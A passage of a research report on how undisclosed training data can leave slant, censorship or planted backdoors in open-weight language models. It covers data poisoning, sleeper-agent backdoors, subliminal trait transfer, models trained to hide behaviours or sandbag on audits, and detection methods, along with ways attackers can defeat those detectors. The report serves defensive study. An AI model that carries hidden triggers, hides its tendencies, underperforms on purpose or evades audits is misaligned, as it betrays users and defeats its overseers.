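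| Nous Research | Qwen3.8-27B | Answers to 803 prompts that adopted the official line | 22% | 0.9% |

The amount of bias measured before fine-tuning depends heavily on the test. Interpretic and Nous Research started from the same model, but Interpretic counted 86.7% of its answers as censored, while Nous Research found propaganda in 22%. Interpretic used the politically sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set, asked in Chinese. Nous Research drew its prompts from English-language laws, news and research reports, and counted only answers that adopted the government's account, so an answer that refused or changed the subject would not count as propaganda.

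Interpretic's result is hard to assess because the company describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code. On its model page, it doesn't name the model that judged the answers or report any human checks. Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer may still be wrong. Hirundo used what it calls behavioural unlearning, which targets a behaviour instead of particular knowledge, and measured the effect with questions it had written. By 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication of either result.

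Nous Research's method is closer to what the hospital would do. The team fine-tuned the model, using an American open model called Inkling as the teacher, and released the training data, test questions and weights. The training set had 52.8 million tokens (Razzaq, 2026, *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B*), about five times as many as in the hospital's 20,000 examples. Before training, the team removed every training prompt that overlapped with the test.

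Its test also scores propaganda and accuracy separately. For each prompt, the team took two to four facts from a dated source article. Grok 4.7, another company's model, recorded whether the answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact, and had to quote the offending phrase to mark an answer as propaganda. The fact score runs from 0 to 5, and a single contradicted fact reduces it to 0. The team adjusted the scoring rules using 25 prompts that it had also graded by hand.

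| Model | Answers with propaganda | Average fact score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, original | 22% | 2.32 |
| Arete-27B | 0.9% | 2.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0.5% | 2.58 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.3% | 3.65 |
| Inkling (the teacher) | 0.3% | 3.96 |

Propaganda fell by 96%, but the fact score rose by only 0.66 points. Some of the original model's answers stated the facts while also endorsing the government, but suppose for simplicity that every answer with propaganda had scored 0. The other 78% of its answers would then have averaged 2.32/0.78, or 2.97, which is almost exactly Arete's score. In that case, Arete answers the formerly slanted questions about as well as the original model answered the rest, and has gained no other knowledge. This simplified case shows how a correction can remove most of the propaganda and still leave many answers incomplete.

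Missing facts are not necessarily a sign of censorship. Gemma, which has a similar number of parameters, scored lower than Arete even though its answers showed almost no propaganda, so a model of this size may contain less information about Chinese politics than Inkling does. The reason hardly matters to someone who relies on the answer. If the hospital's public health officer asks how a government handled an epidemic, a fluent answer that omits the death toll could mislead them more than a refusal would.

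The company said it aimed to "reinforce Western values", and one of its seven test categories is the state versus the free market. An organisation that wants a politically neutral model would also need to check for pro-Western slant, which a count of Chinese propaganda cannot detect.

These results conflict less with the China Media Project's than they seem to. At 0.9%, Arete would still give about seven slanted answers to the 803 prompts, so it would fail a test that required a model to be completely free of guidance. So would Mistral Large 4, at 0.3%, although the judge may have misclassified some of these answers. Ozerov also found that some non-Chinese models occasionally repeat the party's narratives. His results for modified Qwen models fall between the two accounts. Some had less slant than the originals, but he reports that the original lean "can still creep out".

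A buyer also needs to know whether the published correction still works in the version they run. Censorship returned in the quantized version of R1 1776, so a low score for a full-precision model does not show that a compressed version would also score low.

### Training a student on a Chinese model's answers

CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a smaller student model on data generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash instead of reusing the original weights (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). The student was trained for financial work, such as pricing options and calculating the present value of future income. The researchers thought the student might pick up some of DeepSeek's censorship through subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's tendency from outputs that do not openly express it.

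The researchers tested this with 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a question about China and a similar question about something else. Models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged the answers. The censorship did not carry over from the teacher to the student. Asked about Uyghur detention camps, the teacher replied that there was no evidence they existed, while the student wrote that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

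The control prompts help separate censorship from general evasiveness, and using four judges is more reliable than using one. But the study covers only one teacher model and one student model, and it does not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT sells distilled models to companies in regulated industries, although it says it does not use Chinese models in them.

This result is also less surprising than it would be after fine-tuning a Chinese model, because a distilled student starts with its own weights and learns only from the answers in its training set. Abeja started with Qwen's weights, so its model began with everything Qwen had learned about Xinjiang. If a student model could already describe the camps, training it on answers about option pricing is unlikely to change that. Albergotti does not name the student's base model, so it is difficult to tell how much of the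 result comes from distillation and how much from a base without the censorship.

Distillation can pass on censorship in other conditions. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter version of R1 by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs, and that model was heavily censored until Perplexity retrained it, even though its base model was American. The most likely reason for the difference is the content of the training data, since DeepSeek was trying to reproduce R1 as a general assistant, whereas CTGT wanted a financial model. A company that uses a Chinese teacher model could therefore reduce the risk by keeping political subjects out of the teacher's outputs, or by writing those examples another way. It would still need to test the student model, because CTGT's single result doesn't guarantee the same outcome in other cases.

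### Slant in health policy and software

All these corrections targeted answers to political questions, but political slant can also affect professional work. In an example close to the hospital's work, *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that DeepSeek, when asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, supported suppressing protests by the affected parents and justified restrictions on press coverage. A hospital would miss this if it tested only clinical questions, and might miss it if it tested only famous censored subjects. Ozerov found that some models also insert official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China into routine tasks, where a busy user might leave them in.

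Luria describes two early reports of political slant in the code that Chinese models write. The security company CrowdStrike found that mentioning Tibet in a request raised the share of DeepSeek-R1's code that was vulnerable from 19% to 27.2%. When CrowdStrike asked for a web application for a Uyghur community centre, the model left out logins. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models, and three wrote less secure code when the prompt named the US government as the customer.

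Hirundo tested this more strictly with Qwen3-Coder. It repeatedly asked the model to build the same web service, with user accounts and storage for private text, and changed only the phrase that identified the customer. The model built 190 applications for each named customer and 380 for neutral ones. Hirundo then attacked the finished applications with ready-made exploits, so the test counted only weaknesses that an attacker could use, not code that merely looked unsafe.

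At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the applications for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the applications for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone else's private data, compared with about a third for neutral customers. Asking for secure code in the prompt did not help. The figures were then 74% for the US contractor and 59% for neutral customers.

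With about 190 applications per customer, a gap of 11 percentage points is a little more than twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation but not a negligible one. Hirundo also tested only one model, on the task that had shown the clearest gap of the 11 tasks in a small trial. The result is therefore good evidence that the customer's name can affect security in this case, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary programming.

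Luria argues that the experiment proves the weakness is in the model's weights. Hirundo ran the model itself, without Alibaba's servers, so the weakness could hardly be anywhere else. It is harder to tell whether it came from pretraining or post-training, and whether anyone intended it. Luria compares the model to a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden trigger. But according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Hirundo concedes in an appendix that the study cannot show whether anyone put the weakness there on purpose.

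Nous Research points out that this behaviour need not be designed and may follow from the model's general viewpoint. A model trained to treat Hong Kong's democracy movement as hostile might do worse work for it even if the training data contained no deliberately sabotaged programs. The type of customer may also matter, since a democracy group and a football fan club differ in other ways besides their relations with Beijing.

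Hirundo's modified model gives some support to the idea that political slant causes the gap. After the company removed the model's alignment with the party, the three main gaps were no longer statistically significant, and the model produced working applications about as often as before on ten other programming tasks. But in a further comparison, it still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as the effect having moved from the country to the type of organisation.

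## What undisclosed training data can hide

The companies that removed Chinese censorship from Qwen and DeepSeek models knew what to look for because others had already documented it. Most organisations get no such warning about what a base model learned from an undisclosed corpus. The corpus may contain a lot of ordinary web text that repeats one government's point of view. Someone may have added documents to give the model a hidden behaviour. The corpus may also include text generated by other models, which can pass on those models' tendencies even when the text seems unrelated to those tendencies.

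### State media in ordinary web text

Governments can influence models they do not regulate, because they influence what people publish online. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in six studies, five of them about China.

They first looked for state-coordinated media, meaning text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Two documents matched if they shared enough five-word sequences. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold and judged that 85.6% and 94.8% of them involved copying.

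More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents with political keywords, such as the names of leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. The paper points out that the matching documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one, but this compares copied passages with whole pages from one website. The ratio was 12 to one when the team searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way.

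Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have collected most of the copied text. State outlets tend to make their articles free to read, while some independent newspapers are suing to keep theirs out of training data.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested five of the companies' models indirectly. They picked the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the web. This suggests that the models saw state media in training, but it does not show how much of it they remember overall, because the team chose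 phrases that a model would be likely to memorise. The rates were substantially higher when the team repeated the test on newer models.

### Which results are causal

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment with Llama 2 13B, whose training data included very little Chinese text. Researchers further pretrained copies of the model on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third on ordinary web text. The researchers then gave every copy the same instruction tuning in English. They asked 144 questions about China and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model without the extra pretraining.

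After being trained on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect. The wording of the scripted articles probably explains their larger effect, since the unscripted news covered similar topics in the same years. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese.

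The experiment shows that such text can shift a model's answers and that the shift can survive instruction tuning, but it is weaker evidence about commercial models. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. The model was also trained on the articles at the end of pretraining, when text probably has more influence, whereas a normal corpus mixes them with other text. The instruction tuning was not designed to correct political slant, so the result is not evidence that targeted fine-tuning would fail.

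For commercial models, the team could vary only the language of the question. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language had been used. The assistants found the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% to 88.2% across four models. Real users' questions gave similar results.

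This is also an experiment, but it shows only that the language of a question changes the answer. It cannot show that state media is the reason, because Chinese text that the state did not influence may also be more favorable to China than English text is.

The sixth study, which is purely correlational, covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. In countries with little press freedom, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were more critical. The pattern did not appear when the team asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it does not simply reflect some languages being more positive. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including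 how much independent text exists in their languages. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

Choosing an American base model therefore reduces this kind of slant but doesn't eliminate it. DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the team's prompts, but GPT-4o's own answers were usually more favourable when the question was in Chinese.

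The influence need not be political or deliberate. In a smaller study of national vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public health bodies affect models in a similar way. If so, a parent who asks the hospital's model in Polish when a child needs a vaccine might get the Polish schedule, even if the hospital is in another country. The doctors would be unlikely to write training examples to correct this, because the model would seem to have learned the right schedule when tested in English.

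### Behaviour that someone planted

Data poisoning means adding text to a training set to change how a model behaves. It became a prominent concern for language models with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues gave Anthropic models backdoors, such as one that made a model write insecure code, and found that standard safety training did not remove them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models with hidden reasoning.

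Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an outsider who can only publish web pages could not do. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the more realistic case in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poisoned text. They then gave the models ordinary instruction tuning and preference training, and checked whether four planted behaviours were still measurable.

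Three of the behaviours planted through poisoned training text survived fine-tuning. In some models, a trigger produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, while the output without it looked normal. This behaviour survived even when poisoned text made up only 0.001% of the corpus. Another trigger made models repeat the private instructions they had received, and in models with more than a billion parameters it worked better than a hand-written attack on a clean model. The third behaviour needed no trigger: models learned to favour one product over another, or to repeat a factual error, whenever anyone asked about it. A tester could find a bias towards a particular drug, for example, with an ordinary question, but only if they thought to ask about that drug.

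The fourth behaviour, complying with dangerous requests that contained a trigger, did not survive post-training. The poisoned models were then no less safe than clean ones. The trigger still changed their behaviour, often by making the output incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn the full behaviour.

Souly and colleagues found that larger training corpora were not harder to poison. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Adding 250 poisoned documents gave every model a backdoor that made it produce gibberish, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes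 up for the smaller share of poisoned data. The researchers tested only simple behaviours, so more complicated ones may need more documents.

### Does later training remove it?

That result shows how easily someone can plant a backdoor, but not how long it lasts. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B, an open-data model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The trigger almost stopped working after they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5, which had acquired a similar backdoor through fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%.

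The team calls this simulated alignment, with German answers standing in for harmful ones. But the examples targeted the behaviour the team had planted, and a downstream developer would not know what that behaviour was. The team says it has not tested whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during instruction tuning in four Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so that a trigger phrase made the models comply with dangerous requests. Preference training on a clean, widely used safety dataset, with either DPO or reinforcement learning, then brought the trigger's success rate close to zero in every model.

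However, poisoned preference data too weak to create a backdoor on its own could restore the old one. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training had deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. Similarly, Jain's team found that models relearned forgotten plot twists faster than models that had never known them learned them.

| Experiment | When researchers planted the behaviour | Later training | What remained |
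|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Fine-tuning | Standard safety training | Backdoors survived, especially in larger models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Ordinary instruction tuning and DPO | Three of four behaviours |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Pretraining | Examples against the planted behaviour | Almost nothing |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuning | Examples against the planted behaviour | Success rate below 30% |
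| Sanderson and colleagues | Instruction tuning | Clean preference training on safety data | Almost nothing, but easier to restore |

Most of these results make sense if removing a planted behaviour depends on whether the later training covers it. Safety data contains many dangerous requests, so it trains a model against complying with them, even if no example contains the trigger. An ordinary conversation dataset contains little that would train a model out of preferring a particular printer. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and *Sleeper Agents* fits it less well, although its models differed from the later ones in size and in how they reasoned.

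Work since *Sleeper Agents* has found that planting a backdoor in pretraining takes far less text than researchers had assumed, and that standard post-training can suppress at least some dangerous backdoors. But the evidence for suppression comes mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the *Sleeper Agents* finding that backdoors last longer in larger models is still a reason for concern.

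Training on harmless data can also weaken a backdoor, but slowly. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning and then continued with ordinary examples, its success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 ordinary examples, five times as many as the hospital has. If a product code makes the hospital's model recommend a certain drug, the doctors' examples would probably help most by including many decisions about that drug and its alternatives.

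### Traits passed on through model-written text

Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025. In one example, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the owl. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5 7B.

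Cloud's team argued that the teacher and student must start from the same base model. A simplified version of their reasoning starts with a teacher whose weights differ from the student's by a small amount δ. On the number prompts, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. If the student takes one training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ. This change never points away from δ, because

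δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

Imitating the numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the student may pick up the preference for owls as a result. A student with a different base model responds differently to weight changes, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small training step, and it assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights, whereas in the owl experiment it came from a prompt.

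*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that a prompted trait transfers because the prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction and the student learns to reproduce that shift. The researchers extracted such directions for ten traits from a Qwen and an Olmo model. Adding a direction to a model's activity most reliably helped it predict number lists when the lists and the direction came from the same model. Part of each direction seems to be specific to one model, which would explain why traits transfer less well between different models.

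A shared base helps a teacher model pass a preference to its student, but it isn't essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models and counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's animal more than every control model did. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median rise in preference was 35.3 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and were pretrained on their data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. A few of those runs had much larger rises, up to 61.1 points.

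The advantage of a shared base disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every next token instead of from its written output. Developers increasingly use this kind of distillation in post-training. An organisation that only collects a model's written answers is in a situation closer to the number experiments, in which a different base gave considerable protection. But these were very small models with harmless preferences, and the largest effects in Pythia often came after training long enough to damage the student's language.

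The fine-tuning method also affects how strongly a hidden preference transfers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that loved cats. After full fine-tuning, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. With LoRA at rank 1, it did so 87% of the time. Lower ranks made the transfer stronger, even though LoRA restricts how the weights can change. The researchers suggest that such restrictions favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to fit the data.

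*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* went further and concluded that the effect depends on LoRA. Feng's team disputes this because full fine-tuning also passed on the trait when they used far more data. Tang's team also found transfer without LoRA. For each rank, Feng's team reported the result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

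Number lists are unusual training data, but a variant called phantom transfer uses ordinary instructions. The teacher has a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, and a filter removes every answer that seems to show it. Students still acquire the preference, even when their base model differs from the teacher's. Later researchers found that the filtered answers contained faint traces of the preference that people and models could often spot, so the transfer may result from imperfect filtering rather than true subliminal learning. Either way, an organisation with an imperfect filter would have the same problem.

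Preferences for animals do little harm, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can also pass on a backdoor and a tendency to hack in a simulated working environment. The paper calls this an existence proof and describes the effect as sensitive to the exact setup. Transfer is not automatic, since CTGT's financial model did not pick up DeepSeek's censorship.

The hospital could create the conditions for subliminal learning without noticing. Suppose its doctors are short of time and ask a chat model to draft some of the 20,000 answers. If the chat model shares a base with the model they are fine-tuning, and they use LoRA to save money, both factors strengthen the effect. Checking every draft for medical errors might not help, because entirely correct drafts could still pass on the chat model's traits. Using a drafting model from a different family would be an easy precaution.

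### Which problems are likely, and which fine-tuning removes

Slant from ordinary sources is by far the most likely of these problems. Any model trained on a large sample of the web has probably absorbed some, even if nobody intended it. The hospital's fine-tuning would leave most of it in place, because training on clinical questions in English does little to change how the model describes a government in Chinese. Targeted training can work well, as Nous Research showed with Arete, but someone first has to notice the slant in the language where it appears.

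Undisclosed training data can also hide traits that a model picked up from text written by other models. Training on such text is now normal, and even Olmo 3, whose training data is public, learned from the answers of models whose data is undisclosed. It is unknown how often this passes on anything harmful, or how well later fine-tuning removes it. Researchers have concentrated on how models acquire these traits, so there is no good basis for assuming that the hospital's fine-tuning examples would erase one.

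Planted behaviour is probably the least common, since an attacker needs a reason to target models and has to get text past the developer's filters. But it could do the most damage, and ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. Whether fine-tuning removes it seems to depend on what the attacker wanted. Broad safety training has a fair chance of suppressing a backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous requests, at least in smaller models. A planted preference for one company's drug would be more likely to survive, because it looks like an ordinary opinion and safety data rarely contradicts it.

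## What can be tested without the training data

Anyone who downloads a model can prompt it as often as they like and inspect every weight, even if the developer has disclosed nothing about its training data. Ordinary tests can put a likely upper limit on how often the model fails on familiar kinds of prompt. Finding a problem nobody has thought of requires other methods, and researchers have tried most of these mainly on models in which they had planted the problems themselves.

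### What a clean result proves

Suppose the hospital's testers draw 3,000 prompts at random from the questions and letters the model will handle, and find nothing wrong with any answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent prompts produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

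For 3,000 prompts the limit is 0.1%. At that rate, if the staff use the model 200,000 times a year, there could still be up to 200 failures a year.

The prompts have to be independent. If the testers wrote 30 cases and reworded each one 100 times, and the model treats every version of a case alike, they have in effect tested only 30 prompts, and the limit is about 10%.

The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. If all 3,000 were in English, the result gives no limit for Polish. Rare triggers are even harder to test for. Suppose a product code that makes the model recommend a certain drug appears in one letter in 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 letters has a 97% chance of not containing it. Even if the model failed every time the code appeared, its overall failure rate would be only 0.001%, so the 0.1% limit would be correct but would not help testers detect the trigger.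 To have a 95% chance of including the code at least once, they would need about 300,000 letters. If the trigger is a phrase that nobody writes by accident, testing more ordinary letters will not reveal it.

### Searching for problems that nobody has listed

A fixed test contains only the problems its designers thought of. The topic crawler that Rager and colleagues used on R1 1776 gets its topics from the model instead. It starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and writes the opening of the model's answer, such as the beginning of a list of forbidden topics, for the model to continue. It then removes duplicates and checks which of the remaining topics the model refuses to discuss. Each refused topic becomes the starting point for another list, as a web crawler follows links from page to page.

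The researchers tried this on Tulu 3 8B, whose published tuning data covers 36 topics that the model should refuse or handle with care. They report that the crawler found 31 of these within 1,000 prompts, although their breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics revealed 28, with fewer prompts. The crawler was more useful on the 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, where it found the refused political topics that direct questions did not reveal.

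The crawler also found the censorship in the quantized R1 1776. Perplexity's fixed benchmark had missed it because the company evaluated the full-precision version. But the crawler detects only refusals, so it would not flag a model that answers every question with the official line.

Alignment auditing is a broader search, in which investigators look for any unwanted tendency in a model without knowing in advance what it is. To test this method, researchers hide a tendency in a model and ask others to find it. In an exercise that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams found the hidden tendency, which was to exploit flaws in the way the model's training scored answers. In another exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests. Human audits are also slow. In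 a trial round of that exercise, which involved little effort at concealment, the investigators had 40 person-hours to examine five models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to make such exercises repeatable. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

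The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when a second model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Another successful tool made the target model write the user's next message. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When it had to write as the user, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed this up and found the favouritism.

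Tools that inspect a model's internal activity helped less. One that pushed the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the model often reported faults it did not have and the agent then investigated them.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Inherited tendencies also come from documents, but web text is much less concentrated than the 40,000 documents used here, which described the same behaviour in the same fictional model.

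The hospital could run an agent like this cheaply, and a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more. But every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, and the agent was told there was one to find. The success rates therefore don't show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there.

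### Comparing a model with one that testers trust

Many organisations download a model that a third party has fine-tuned from a public base. If they trust the base, they can compare the two models to look for what the third party added. Researchers call this model diffing.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing it on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method subtracts the weights of the base from those of the suspect model:

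ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

It then finds the main directions of this difference in each layer and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. However, the researchers chose these target words in advance, and a real auditor would have to recognise the important word in a list of mostly irrelevant ones.

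An attacker can defeat each type of comparison. When the team trained backdoored models to behave like the base on ordinary prompts, methods that compare outputs or internal activity largely stopped working, but comparing weights still worked. Rearranging the model's hidden units largely defeated the weight comparison but not the other methods, so no single method withstood both attacks.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also found false detections. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as highly in the control model. This method can detect that a model learned to recognize a phrase during fine-tuning, but not whether the phrase causes harmful behavior, so an auditor would still have to try the phrase on the model.

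Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reduces such errors by comparing the suspect with several clean fine-tuned models as well as the base. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token. Used directly, this measure is almost worthless, because two unrelated clean models gave token rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts it into a standard score:

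z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. With the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" highest of 49,152 tokens. A related detection test flagged none of six clean models. The models were very small and were trained on an artificial task. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it, without giving anything up, by penalising a high score during training.

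Activation-matched fine-tuning looks for unusual behaviour without comparing weights directly. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a second model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts but has no examples of the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models new prompts and add up the differences between them across all layers:

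score(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(copy, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

Here hₗ is the activity in layer l for the prompt x. A high score means the suspect is doing something the copy did not learn. A second version of the score compares only the direction of the activity and usually separates the groups of prompts better.

The team tested eight backdoored models. Prompts that contained the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. An auditor doesn't know the trigger, so the results for related prompts matter more. One model quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user sounded obsessed with the series. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not activate this backdoor, but they scored about 6 standard deviations above average. When the team tried to train the backdoor to escape detection, this group of prompts fell from first to 86th of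 518 groups, but the backdoor then activated on only 13% of its triggers.

The signal for Chinese censorship was much weaker. Politically sensitive questions about China scored 5.0 standard deviations above average in Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 in a DeepSeek model. About 5% of harmless groups would exceed a cut-off of 1.6 by chance, so an auditor testing 518 groups would have to look through about 26 false alarms. Some alarms also occur because two models with different instruction tuning refuse different requests, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish these from tampering. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and warn that a clean result does not prove nothing is hidden.

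A meaningless trigger, such as a random string, has no related prompts that could reveal it. The hospital might find a bias towards one drug by testing many prompts about medicines, but it would probably miss a bias triggered by a product code that resembles no other text.

### When the base model is the suspect

The hospital has a problem that these comparisons don't solve. It did the fine-tuning itself, so it already knows what the base model was trained on last, and its doubts concern everything before that. Suppose the base model's weights are W + b, where b is the part responsible for an inherited problem, and fine-tuning adds f. Subtracting the base from the tuned model gives

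(W + b + f) − (W + b) = f

The inherited part cancels out. The hospital would learn what its own examples had changed and nothing about what they had left in place.

Some methods need a trusted model even though their descriptions suggest otherwise. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) calls its detector "knowledge-free" because it requires no information about the trigger. The detector relies on the paper's finding that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily, so it compares how easily the suspect model and a clean baseline model learn a new backdoor.

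Other methods need a trusted model only to prepare the test. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) compared clean and backdoored models and found that different backdoors often activated the same internal features. Suppressing one of these features caused a 96% drop in the success of a backdoor that made a model misjudge film reviews, but only a 42% drop when the team had planted similar behaviour by editing the weights directly. A classifier trained on one backdoor could recognise the triggers of others. The hospital could use such a classifier to monitor incoming letters without guessing the trigger in advance. But Mahmoud and colleagues assumed their starting models were clean, so it is uncertain how well the features would reveal a backdoor introduced during pretraining.

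*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed by Microsoft researchers, that examines only the suspect model. Backdoored models tend to memorise the text used to train the backdoor into them. The scanner gets the model to reproduce some of this text, looks for repeated phrases and checks whether any of them produces the unusual patterns of attention and output that triggers cause. According to Khilar, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives.

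This is the most promising result for an organisation without a trusted model, but the scanner has limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner mainly finds fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak signs of memorised text. Because the scanner looks for triggers, it would not find a stereotype or political slant that is always present.

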